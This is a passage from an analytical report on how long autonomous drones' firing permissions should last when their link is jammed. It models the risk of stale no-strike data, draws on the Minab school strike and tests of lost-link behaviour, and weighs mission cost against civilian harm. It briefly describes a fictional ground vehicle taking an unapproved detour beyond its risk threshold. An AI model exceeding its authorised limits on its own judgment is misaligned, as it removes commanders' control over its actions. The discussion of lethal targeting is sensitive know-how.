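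Gray and Cheriton chose their lease length from measurements. They recorded file use while a computer rebuilt a large program, and counted 0.864 reads per second. With a ten-second lease, keeping copies consistent took about a tenth of the traffic that a check at every read would have required. Longer leases reduced the traffic only a little further.

Their formula doesn't carry over to weapons, because a badly chosen lease only slows a computer system down, whereas a firing permission that lasts too long can kill people. But armed forces could copy the practice of measuring first and setting different terms for different data. A file that many people keep changing might get a lease of zero. Likewise, permission to fire might last a few minutes or no time at all in a district where a field hospital is looking for a new building, but days in a remote stretch of seabed.

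Old target checks may be the most useful data for deciding how long a permission to strike should last. Commands could take every target that staff cleared in past operations and compare it with the no-strike list and control measures as they stood 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes later. The share of targets that fail each later check estimates how risky a permission of that length would have been. If 2 targets in 1,000 fail after 30 minutes and 9 fail after two hours, a commander can weigh the added risk against the launchers a drone might destroy in the extra 90 minutes. Records of airspace amendments could similarly help set the lifetimes of permissions to track and move.

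These estimates would need a margin for error. Even if none of 1,000 targets failed the later check, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. The lists also omit unreported hospitals and add others late, so the comparison would understate the danger. Staff could add the measured delay between a site's first report and its listing, and use investigations of past strikes to look for sites that were never listed.

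Once a war is under way, there will probably be pressure to lengthen permission lifetimes. Commanders will hear every week about launchers that escaped, while strikes on newly protected places will be rarer and may take months to investigate. A command could guard against this by requiring someone outside the mission's chain of command to review both kinds of error before approving any longer lifetime.

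## How likely the vehicle's copy is to be wrong

The three views differ on how often a vehicle's copy of its limits is wrong, how much is lost by restricting the vehicle, and what the law requires of a weapon that nobody can recall. The case for stopping depends most on the first. There would be little reason to ground a drone for losing its link if copies were almost never wrong, but if a morning of jamming made one copy in three wrong, few commanders would want the drone to keep firing.

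### The chance of missing a change

A rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that the changes that matter to a drone arrive at random, at an average rate r, and that its copy has age A. The chance that at least one change has arrived since the copy was last correct is then

1 − exp(−rA)

The formula comes from dividing the time into short slices. With an average of one change a day, each hour has roughly a 1 in 24 chance of a change, so the chance of six hours in a row without one is (23/24)⁶, or 77%. As the slices get shorter, this approaches 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the vehicle has missed a change.

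The copy's age can be much greater than the flight time. Suppose a drone loses its link on take-off at 06:00 and finds a target at noon. The copy is 6 hours old if its data were correct at take-off, but 18 hours old if the ground crew loaded a file that staff had saved at 18:00 the evening before.

The record at headquarters may also have been wrong from the start. Call the chance of that s. The copy is right only if the source was right and nothing has changed since, so the chance that it is wrong is

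1 − (1 − s)exp(−rA)

The table uses both formulas. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 2% for s.

| Relevant changes | Age of the copy | Chance of a missed change | Chance that the copy is wrong, with s at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate | 0 (perfect link) | 0% | 2% |
| One in ten days | 6 hours | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| One in ten days | 18 hours | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| One a day | 6 hours | 22% | 24% |
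| One a day | 18 hours | 53% | 54% |

In the quiet district, a bad source adds almost as much risk as six hours without a link, but its effect is barely noticeable in the busy district.

The formula can also be used to find the expiry time for a given level of risk. A commander who accepted a 1% chance of a missed change could let the copy age for 2.4 hours if changes averaged one every ten days, but for only 14 minutes if they averaged one a day. The 30-minute firing permission in the patrol example would carry a risk of 0.2% in the quiet district and 2.1% in the busy one. If s is 2%, no expiry time, however short, can bring the total risk down to 1%.

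### Which changes count

How likely the copy is to be wrong depends heavily on which changes count as relevant. Suppose staff make four changes a day somewhere in the northern district. A drone out of contact for six hours then has a 63% chance of missing at least one, so its copy is probably wrong somewhere.

Most of those changes won't affect any particular shot. A no-fire circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 4% of a district of 20 square kilometres. If each change draws one such circle in a random place, the circle has about a 4% chance of covering the launcher in front of the drone. Someone could truthfully quote the 63% to argue for restriction or the 4% to argue for carrying on, but the 4% is closer to what matters for a decision to fire. It is probably too low, however, because hospitals and launchers aren't placed at random. Both need roads and tend to end up among buildings.

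Short-lived measures lower the risk too. If staff add one measure a day and each lasts exactly two hours, only a measure added in the two hours before the drone acts can still be in force. At 18 hours, the chance that the drone is missing such a measure is 8% instead of 53%. A two-hour limit may suit an airspace closure for artillery fire, but a measure protecting a hospital set up in a school can be needed for weeks.

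Some changes loosen limits. If half of the changes in the busy district do, the chance that a six-hour-old copy lacks a new prohibition falls from 22% to 12%. A drone that hasn't received a loosened limit may miss an opportunity, but it won't fire somewhere headquarters has closed as a result.

### Fast fighting and jamming come together

The model's most serious flaw is assuming that changes arrive at a steady rate, whether or not the link is up. In a war they cluster: when a front line gives way, hospitals move, commanders redraw boundaries and friendly units turn up in new places, all within hours. The enemy is also most likely to jam the link at those times.

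In an invented example, ten relevant changes occur over ten days, an average of one a day. The rate is 0.1 a day on the nine quiet days and 9.1 on the one day of heavy fighting. A drone that loses its link for six hours has a 2.5% chance of missing a change on a quiet day and a 90% chance on the day of heavy fighting.

If links failed on random days, clustering would lower the average chance of a missed change during a failure to 11% over the ten days, half of what the steady model gives, because most failures would fall on quiet days. But if the link fails on half of all days with heavy fighting and on only one quiet day in twenty, just over half of all failures fall on days of heavy fighting, and the chance rises to 48%.

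Losing the link is some evidence that the situation is changing, though a broken antenna over a quiet sea is much weaker evidence than jamming over a town under attack. A planner using the formula should therefore use the rate of change during outages, which may be several times the campaign average.

Headquarters is likely to update the official list more slowly on the same days. If requests for new no-fire areas arrive three times as fast and the same few officers approve them, some requests will wait longer, and the list will lag further behind events. This raises s when r is high and A is long.

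### Real rates and real outages

Public figures for any of these inputs are scarce. Airspace control orders are typically issued daily, but we can't tell from that how many measures change each day, or how many of those changes would affect a given drone. One relevant change a day seems plausible for a town with a front line moving through it, and at most one every ten days for a quiet rear area, but both are guesses.

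Evidence from Ukraine on links is similarly incomplete. Operators there expect jamming within minutes of launch, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. This indicates when an outage may start but not how long it lasts, which determines the age of the copy. Many Ukrainian attack drones also fly for less than an hour, so the limits have little time to change even if the link fails at once.

Undersea vehicles, by contrast, have long gaps in contact that planners schedule in advance. A vehicle that surfaces every 12 hours carries a 12-hour-old copy just before it surfaces. At one relevant change a day, the chance that it has missed one would be 39%. On a remote stretch of seabed, where one change in a hundred days may be more realistic, the chance would be 0.5%. An undersea vehicle that is out of contact most of the time can therefore be less likely to have an outdated copy than a drone that has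 been out of contact for an hour over a battle.

Commands that start measuring outages should record the length of each outage, because the share of time a link works can be misleading. A link that works 95% of the time is down for 72 minutes a day. If those minutes are spread over thousands of dropouts lasting a second or two, the vehicle's copy stays almost current. If they come all at once, the copy is more than an hour old by the end, and the outage probably coincides with an attack.

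### Minab, where the source was wrong

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab shows the harm a wrong source can do. The US and Israel began attacking Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, and the school's staff were sending children home. Many parents had 30 minutes or less between the first notice of the closure and the strike. A teacher who was in the yard with preschoolers remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at about 11:16 and a second hitting the building less than a minute later. Some survivors of the first had taken shelter in the prayer room, where, according to a Red Crescent doctor, the second struck.

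These details come from Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. By October it had identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. At least 95 more people were wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults, but in April the county prosecutor had corrected an earlier total of 168 down to 156. Airwars counted only people it could trace through sources other than the prosecutor's list, so its figure is probably the most reliable minimum.

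Reporting on the cause began within two weeks. On 11 March, the New York Times (2026) was first to report the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated label, citing people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. Later that day, Ali and Stewart (2026) reported in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* that two sources had told Reuters that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.

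In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the record as early as 2019. The site stayed on the list anyway, and officials kept revalidating it as a legitimate target. Kaine asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising such doubts and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

Later accounts of the inquiry pointed to the same lapse. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that described two central failures: officials missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. Together with CNN's earlier report that a surveillance tool's findings never reached the database, this suggests that the military had the right information in at least two places, though no one used it to correct the record that planners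 relied on.

Officials reportedly bypassed the targeting software's warnings about old entries, and The New Arab adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. A warning that people can dismiss is weak protection when they have more old records than time to check them. A drone's software should therefore block firing when its data are too old, instead of displaying a warning.

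None of these accounts reports that a lost link caused the strike. In the model, A could have been zero and the copy would still have been wrong.

The repeated revalidation also causes a problem for any rule based on age, because each review can put a recent date on a record without anyone checking it against what is on the ground. A drone might then read that staff confirmed an entry last month, when it was last correct ten years ago. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the related point that the reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with older ones. The date on a record should therefore show when someone last compared it with fresh evidence, not when someone last signed off on the same old file.

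### What Washington has and has not admitted

The US government has not fully accepted responsibility. As of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians at Minab, according to Airwars, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's result.

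The military had clearer information internally. It completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the US was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. Yet more than 120 days later, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings.

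CNN's sources said that by early July commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official, however, said that a separate investigation by someone outside CENTCOM was meant to replace that stage. Its findings reached CENTCOM in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to mistakes that went back years and needed further study. In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after November's midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

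The secrecy may have affected other targets. CNN's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the same sources also complained that the Pentagon and CENTCOM now restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share. If one old record is wrong, others that analysts made at the same time in the same way are suspect, but staff cannot check them if they don't know what went wrong.

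### How often the source is wrong

Minab proves that s is above zero but is little help in estimating its size. The Decoder reports that the AI model Claude, working inside the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If the school was among them, which isn't clear, one known error in 1,000 targets would be 0.1%. But the world noticed this error only because so many children died. If a missile hit an empty warehouse listed in the database as a barracks, probably nobody outside the military would hear of it.

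The largest collection of past cases has a similar limitation. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm that CNA, a US research organisation, has analysed. It found that somebody often knew a detail that would have stopped the attack if more people had heard it, which fits both Kunduz and Minab. It also identifies other causes, including poor knowledge of where civilians are, assumptions without evidence, and a failure to consider safer ways of attacking.

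All 2,000 cases ended in harm, so researchers can use them to study why attacks go wrong but not how often. To estimate the rate, they would also need records of attacks in which the data were right, and of attacks in which the data were wrong but nobody was hurt. Lewis and colleagues add that military assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm, so the count of bad outcomes is probably too low.

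Analysts could get a better estimate by drawing 400 records at random from the target database and comparing each with current imagery. If 8 were wrong, the best estimate of s would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. A similar audit of the no-strike list would find wrong coordinates and closed clinics, but not hospitals missing from the list. To find those, analysts would have to sample buildings at random and check whether each one that needs protection is listed.

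The formula for missed changes also suggests how the chance of error grows as a record ages. If one site in 500 changes its use in a way that matters each year, a record that nobody has checked for ten years has a 2% chance of being wrong, while one checked a year ago has a 0.2% chance. At the same rate, six more hours without a link would add less than one chance in half a million. For permanent buildings, checking old records is therefore a much better use of time than improving the radio. For field hospitals, patrols and ceasefires, a recent check does little good unless news of the next change can reach the drone.

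### Passing updates from one vehicle to another

A drone that cannot reach headquarters may still be able to reach another drone. Suppose the drone over the northern district lost its link at 08:00, while a second drone on the edge of the jammed area stayed in contact until 10:20 and received the no-fire area around the school at 10:10. If the two came within radio range before 11:00, the second could pass on the update, and the hospital would be safe. At 11:00 the first drone's copy would then be 40 minutes old instead of three hours old. At one relevant change a day, its chance of having missed a change would fall from 12% to under 3%.

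The most detailed recent test of this kind of sharing comes from civilian aviation. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (Sabet, 2026) examines how delivery drones and other small aircraft could share crowded airspace over cities. Ten times a second, each drone broadcasts its position, its planned movements for the next few seconds and how reliable its data are. It sends further messages only when it needs to coordinate with a neighbour, for example over which of them uses a landing pad first. All this information has an expiry time, after which drones stop relying on it.

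Sabet flew six drones with such radios and no relay on the ground, then simulated denser traffic of 50 to 250 vehicles per square kilometre. Some of the tests delayed news of a changed airspace limit or a temporary obstacle by 2 to 24 seconds, and in the worst case the news also spread only half as completely as it should have. At 50 vehicles per square kilometre, drones that shared information completed 1,960 to 2,660 operations an hour and never had to hold. Drones that didn't share completed 1,060 to 1,290, with 28 to 79 holds. Across this set of tests, drones that shared information reacted to the changed limits an average of 3.4 seconds earlier.

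Some of that difference may come from other software rather than from sharing. The drones with sharing could also settle conflicts with their neighbours locally, while the others had to get a new plan from a central service or, as a last resort, dodge.

In other tests, both groups ran the same local software, so those tests better isolate the effect of sharing. When Sabet degraded the drones' sensors at 150 vehicles per square kilometre, sharing cut the number of times that drones lost track of a neighbour from 14,636 to 201, and conflicts between aircraft from about 21 to 1. But throughput also fell, because drones with sharing behaved more cautiously when their information was poor.

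The benefit shrinks as the airspace fills up and messages get lost:

| Vehicles per square kilometre | Share of messages that neighbours received | How well sharing worked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82–85% | Usable unless the radio links were badly impaired |
| 100 | 71–75% | Depended on the scenario |
| 150 | 55–60% | Depended on the scenario, with more reliance on fallback |
| 250 | 31% | Broke down |

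As messages become late or scarce, the software falls back in steps, relying on fewer neighbours, allowing for more uncertainty about where they will go and making more use of last-resort collision avoidance. With badly impaired links, about three quarters of messages arrived too late to use even at 50 vehicles per square kilometre. At 150 vehicles per square kilometre with good links, the drones with sharing completed 853 operations an hour, compared with 1,152 for those without. With badly impaired links, the figures were 507 and 840. However, the drones without sharing had to hold for more than two minutes on average, which those with sharing avoided.

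### What carries over to a jammed battlefield

The delays Sabet studied last seconds, while those that endanger the hospital last hours. If there is one relevant change a day, a copy that is 24 seconds old has about a 0.03% chance of being out of date. Reacting 3.4 seconds sooner matters a great deal when two aircraft are heading for the same landing pad, but hardly at all when a hospital moved an hour ago. The results therefore support the idea that neighbouring drones can pass each other small, urgent updates, but they do not measure how much sharing would reduce the risk from an old no-strike list.

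The interference was also mild by military standards. In Sabet's worst class of radio trouble, 6% of messages were lost, and crowding increased the losses further. A jammer is meant to block nearly all messages, and it may block the links between drones as well as the link to headquarters. Sharing would help most where the jamming is patchy, or where drones can still reach each other over short distances while the link to headquarters is down.

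Military drones may be too far apart to pass on updates quickly, rather than too crowded. The northern district covers 20 square kilometres, so even 50 vehicles per square kilometre would mean 1,000 drones. In Sabet's tests the radios typically reached 700 to 1,300 metres. If ten drones were spread over the district and their radios reached one kilometre, each would have only one or two others within range at a time. An update could still spread as drones came within range of each other, but it would take minutes or longer, and some drones might not get it before they fired.

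A group of drones cannot learn of a change that none of them has received, however well their radios work. If a jammer cuts off every drone over the town at 08:00, all their copies are equally old, and exchanging them doesn't reduce the 12% chance that each has missed a change by 11:00. Drones also shouldn't settle a disagreement about limits by majority vote, because most of them may have missed the same change. If one drone has version 118 of the no-strike data and nine have version 117, the nine are out of date. Headquarters could help by sending updates first to the drone with the best link and letting it carry them to the others.

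A relayed update needs the same protection against forgery as a direct one. When attackers flooded the drones with fake messages in one of Sabet's tests, the drones rejected all 166,744 with authentication on and accepted 163,874 with it off. For limits on firing, each drone should check headquarters' signature on the update, not only the identity of the drone that passed it on. An enemy who captured one drone could then resend old updates but not write new ones.

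Sharing the database would not have corrected the record on Minab, because every vehicle would have received the same wrong entry. Their agreement might even have made the entry look more trustworthy. Sharing what the drones see could help more. If one drone films children in a painted playground beside a building listed in the database as a barracks, it can warn the others to hold fire there until a person has looked at the pictures. The software would have to recognise the scene, and some warnings would be false. Each false warning would let a real target go, so the value of sharing what drones see depends partly on how serious it is to miss a target.

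## What restriction costs in mission performance

When the drone over the northern district holds its fire at 11:00, it spares the hospital but also the launcher, which may fire its rockets that afternoon. Missed targets are the most obvious way that restricting a vehicle hurts its mission, but there are others.

One effect of restriction is less time on task. If the drone turns for home as soon as the link fails at 08:00, it gives up four hours of a six-hour patrol, including all the filming it could have done without firing. The simulation study *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that crews also have to recharge a returned drone, maintain it and reprogram its route before it can go out again. Small drones that stay close to their operators lose less time. In tests in May 2023, described in the *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE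 Testing Handbook* (2025), three small drones flew home automatically in one to three minutes from distances of up to 1,200 metres.

Restriction can also lead to the loss of vehicles. A drone that circles while it waits for the link to return burns fuel and gives enemy gunners more time to hit it. This matters less for a loitering munition, because its owner loses it whether or not it hits a target.

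The most serious cost may fall on the troops a vehicle supports. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier into a communications dead zone. The vehicle takes an unapproved detour that exceeds its risk threshold. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier arrives. A vehicle that stopped when it lost its link would have left the soldier in the dead zone.

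### A break-even rule

A commander can weigh these losses against the harm that restriction prevents. Let q be the chance that an action breaks a limit the vehicle has not received, V the value of acting, and H the harm if the action does break such a limit. A drone that fires gains V with probability 1 − q and does harm H with probability q, so its average result is

(1 − q)V − qH

A drone that holds its fire scores zero. Firing and holding fire are equally good when q = V/(V + H), and holding fire is better when q is higher.

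If a wrongful strike would do 50 times as much harm as a good strike would do good, the break-even point is 1/51, or 2.0%. If it would do only 5 times as much harm, the break-even point is 1/6, or 16.7%. (This assumes that a strike that breaks a limit achieves nothing useful. If it destroys the launcher anyway, the break-even point is V/H, which gives 2.0% and 20%.)

The rule depends only on the ratio of H to V, but that ratio is hard to estimate. V should include only the value this drone adds. If artillery has a 60% chance of destroying the same launcher ten minutes later, holding fire gives up only 40% of the launcher's value. H is the average harm across all the outcomes that might follow from breaking a limit. A shot 450 metres from the school would break the 500-metre ban but would probably hurt nobody. If one breach in five did harm worth 250 times V and the rest did none, H would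 be 50 times V.

The rule measures performance only, so a result in favour of firing doesn't make a strike lawful.

### Why q is smaller than the chance of a stale copy

Most of the changes a drone misses don't affect the shot it is considering. If staff make four changes a day in the northern district, the drone has a 39% chance of missing at least one by 11:00. But if half of the changes loosen limits and each of the others closes a random 4% of the district, q, the chance that a missed change forbids the shot, is only about 1%.

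If H is 50 times V, firing is better when q is 1%. If hospitals and launchers cluster in the same places, q might triple to 3%, which makes holding fire better. On a day of heavy fighting, when changes arrive ten times as fast, q would be almost 10% even if closures were random. A planner can therefore reach either answer with reasonable-looking inputs, which is a good reason to measure them.

Errors that were already in the database at 08:00 don't count towards q, because a drone with a working link would usually have them too. They are a reason to be more careful with every drone, in contact or not.

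### When waiting costs little

Holding fire often delays a strike instead of cancelling it. Let p be the chance that the drone, or another weapon, can still hit the target after headquarters has checked it against the current limits. Waiting then has an average value of p(1 − q)V, because headquarters will refuse the strike if a new limit forbids it. Firing at once is worthwhile only if q is below

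(1 − p)V / ((1 − p)V + H)

This is the earlier rule, except that V is now only the part of the value that waiting would lose. The table shows the highest q at which firing immediately still makes sense.

| Harm from breaking a limit | No second chance | 50% second chance | 90% second chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times V | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 times V | 16.7% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| One fifth of V | 83% | 71% | 33% |

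Suppose launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and leave at random moments. If the drone needs 15 minutes to get back into radio range, and artillery can fire as soon as staff approve the target, the launcher will still be there 78% of the time. With H at 50 times V, this second chance lowers the break-even point from 2.0% to 0.4%. At a q of 1%, the drone should therefore wait, although it should fire if there were no second chance.

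Waiting therefore does little harm to the mission when the target is likely to stay and the link is likely to return, but it does serious harm when the launcher is already driving away or jamming covers the whole route home.

The bottom row of the table is closer to a defensive weapon's situation. If stopping a missile is worth five times the harm of a wrongful shot, an interceptor should fire unless doing so would very likely break a new limit. It will rarely get a second chance, because the missile will have landed by the time anyone answers.

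### One boat out of eight

There is little field evidence on how much a stop rule reduces mission performance, and one of the clearest cases was an accident. In *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics*, Paine and Benjamin (2024) ran eight small uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston for two hours at night. The boats searched for simulated algae blooms, took samples and moved to another zone when a simulated storm approached. Each boat chose its own job using its own data and messages from nearby boats, without a central computer assigning the work.

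About 70 minutes into the mission, a boat called Deb unexpectedly stopped communicating. Its software included a dead-man switch, which stops a machine when it loses contact with its controllers, so Deb stopped its mission. The researchers steered it back to the dock by hand and got it working again, and it rejoined the others about 25 minutes after the failure. The other seven boats kept dividing up the work without new commands.

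Twenty-five minutes is about 2.6% of the 960 minutes that eight boats could have worked in two hours. That is a small loss of working time for stopping a boat that nobody could reach on a busy public river.

The loss was small because only one boat stopped. If a jammer had cut off all eight for the same 25 minutes, a stop rule would have lost 21% of the total time, with no boats left to take over the work. The loss also depends on which broken link triggers the rule. Paine and Benjamin limited the radio range between boats to 160 metres, so every boat was out of touch with others at times. The boats carried on through these gaps, and a rule that stopped them whenever they lost a neighbour would have caused a far larger loss than the rule that stopped Deb.

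The test doesn't show how well the mission would have gone if Deb had carried on. Paine and Benjamin didn't plan the dropout or repeat the mission under another rule.

### Restricting a drone only near its boundary

Restriction can reduce mission performance less if a filter takes over only when the vehicle is about to break a limit, because the vehicle can keep working the rest of the time. Zheng and colleagues distinguish safety methods that preserve the task from those that end it. Deb's dead-man switch ended the task.

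Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, built such a filter for a small racing drone with a human pilot. The filter runs on a 10-gram computer on the drone and contains a backup manoeuvre, which is to brake to a stop and move away from any boundary that is too close. It repeats the same calculation 400 times a second:

1. It predicts what would happen if the drone began the backup manoeuvre now.
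2. It finds the smallest margin by which the drone would stay inside the boundary and come to a stop.
3. It blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

The blend is

command = λ × pilot's command + (1 − λ) × backup command

Here λ is close to 1 when the drone is far from the boundary, so the pilot barely notices the filter. As the margin approaches zero, λ does too, and the backup takes over. The filter also accounts for speed, so a fast drone starts braking earlier than a slow one.

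In one outdoor test, the pilot flew towards an invisible barrier at 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and came no closer than 1.7 metres. In another, with the boundary set half a metre above the ground, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h, then recovered by itself and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground.

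Because λ is low near the boundary, the filter prevents the drone from flying quickly along the edge of its permitted area. Better backup manoeuvres reduce this limitation. A follow-up paper, *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and Ames, 2022), shows that manoeuvres whose commands change over time enlarge the area in which a drone is provably safe, which leaves the operator more freedom.

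This would be a good way to enforce limits on movement for the drone over the northern district. The drone could keep patrolling after 08:00, and the filter would intervene only near closed airspace. But the filter enforces its stored copy of the boundary, so if staff moved the boundary at 09:30, the drone would still stop at the old one. Designers could add a safety margin that grows with the age of the copy, though this would reduce the area the drone could search.

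The method doesn't transfer easily to weapons. A drone can follow 80% of a steering command, but it can't fire 80% of a missile.

### Flight tests without a link

The US research agency DARPA ran the best-known tests of aircraft that keep operating without contact, in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the tests lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and used up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the group its objectives. Testers then cut off communications and GPS for long periods, and the aircraft divided the work among themselves. They found and engaged both planned targets and targets that appeared during the mission, despite a simulated air defence system protecting the targets.

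In CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs and completed their objectives without communications or GPS, according to DARPA (2019). The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the Navy meant to equip. Before CODE, drones that lost contact reverted to their last programmed mission, so carrying on was already the normal response, and CODE added the ability to adapt the plan.

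These tests show that a group of aircraft can keep working towards a commander's objectives when nobody can reach it, but they are much less useful for deciding when it should. DARPA gave no success rates and described no runs under a stricter rule. It also did not report that testers changed a no-fire area or moved a protected site while the aircraft were out of contact, the situation that endangers the hospital. An aircraft that attacked every target that appeared would look equally successful whether or not headquarters had just ruled one of them out.

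Computer simulations suggest that much of the benefit of carrying on comes from storing the plan on board. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), researchers killed the program connected to a simulated survey drone partway through its flight. The drone still reached 27 of its 28 stored mission items. The last item was the return home, and the drone landed safely. When AI language models had to supervise similar flights from outside, only three of nine trials passed.

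Some rules fall between stopping at once and completing the whole mission. A robot in *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), a study of automated mining, followed one when the researchers switched off the wireless network. It finished the task it had just received, then waited for the network to return before reporting that it was done. This rule loses no time if the link returns before the task ends. It would suit a drone filming a street better than one hunting a launcher, because finishing the task could mean firing hours later.

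Carrying on has drawbacks too, because vehicles with outdated information waste effort. *CC-OPI* (2026) simulated drones dividing tasks among themselves. Losing half of all messages added 7.5 kilometres of redundant travel, about 17% more than with no losses. Drones found out late that another drone was handling a task, sometimes only when they met. They still reached a consistent division of tasks, so the lost messages wasted time and fuel but didn't cause failure. In the break-even rule, this waste lowers V.

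### Strike rates in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine have gained much more from continuing without a link. Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Her interviewees said that onboard navigation raised the share of drone strikes that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

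The two sets of figures roughly agree. At a 15% success rate, a unit needs 6.7 drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. Switching off the onboard guidance whenever the link failed would lose much of that gain.

But this software steers only the final approach, usually after an operator has flown the drone towards the target, confirmed it on video and locked on. Hills, buildings and jammers are most likely to cut the link during that approach. Portable Russian jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in 11 seconds, and even a lock-on from one kilometre leaves only 36 seconds until impact.

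If one relevant change occurs a day, the chance of missing one in 36 seconds is about 0.04%, far below the break-even point of 2.0%. The Ukrainian figures are therefore good evidence for letting a weapon finish an attack that a person has just approved, but weak evidence for letting a drone choose a new target after three hours without contact.

They also don't isolate the effect of a lost link, because onboard guidance helps with pilot error, video delays of two to three seconds and moving targets as well as with jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team, gives a rare breakdown of failures in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). He reports that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and friendly jamming about 3%. In about 10% of sorties, the drone hit its target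 but the warhead failed to explode.

If the 31% of sorties that were jammed had done as well as the others, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. Perfect resistance to enemy jamming would therefore have added up to 19 percentage points. That is a big improvement, but much smaller than the jump from 10–20% to 70–80% that Bondar's interviewees described. However, Jajcay's figures come from a single team, and Bondar's interviewees include makers of the technology.

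His account also shows why V can be small. Most of his team's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit, and he couldn't remember a target beyond mortar range. A drone sortie cost about $500 and took about 15 minutes from request to strike, while a good mortar crew could fire a shell costing less than $100 within five minutes. When a mortar can do the same job and its crew has the current no-strike list, keeping the drone from firing reduces mission performance very little.

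The technology has spread since Jajcay left. According to Trench Art, a military newsletter, small attack drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a Russian counterpart, the Tyuvik, which its developers say can strike by itself after an operator chooses the target.

Some of these systems now automate more of the mission. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of drones that operators fly to a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The longer such a drone searches before striking, the less the evidence from 36-second approaches applies to it. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still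 raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

### The experiment nobody has published

None of this evidence compares lost-link rules with each other. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have flown the same missions through the same outages under different rules. Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for the fallback behaviour of autonomous vehicles, and military vehicles need them at least as much.

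A useful test would run each mission under each of at least three rules for losing contact: stop firing at once, carry on under the last orders, or let permissions expire in steps. Testers would have to change some limits during the outage without telling the vehicle, then count the targets it destroyed, the hours it worked, the vehicles lost and the new limits it broke. Some outages should coincide with heavy fighting, because limits change fastest then.

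Most of the runs would have to be simulations because the test would need many missions. If vehicles broke a new limit in 2% of missions under one rule and 4% under another, testers would need about 1,100 missions under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller number of real flights could check that the simulated vehicles, radios and sensors behave realistically. The test would also need an opponent who knows which rule is in force, because a rule that works well in random outages may do badly when the enemy causes them.

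### When jamming makes an area safe

The break-even rule assumes that links fail by accident. If they fail in one encounter in ten, a drone that stops firing when out of contact loses at most a tenth of its shots. But an enemy who knows the drone will stop firing can put a jammer beside every launcher, and the drone may then lose all its shots. This is the best argument against a restrictive default, because the losses grow as the enemy learns to exploit it.

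Keeping a lost-link rule secret would help only for a while, because an enemy could learn it by watching what jammed drones do. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* warns that an adversary may similarly notice drones taking the same routes one after another and prepare for the next one.

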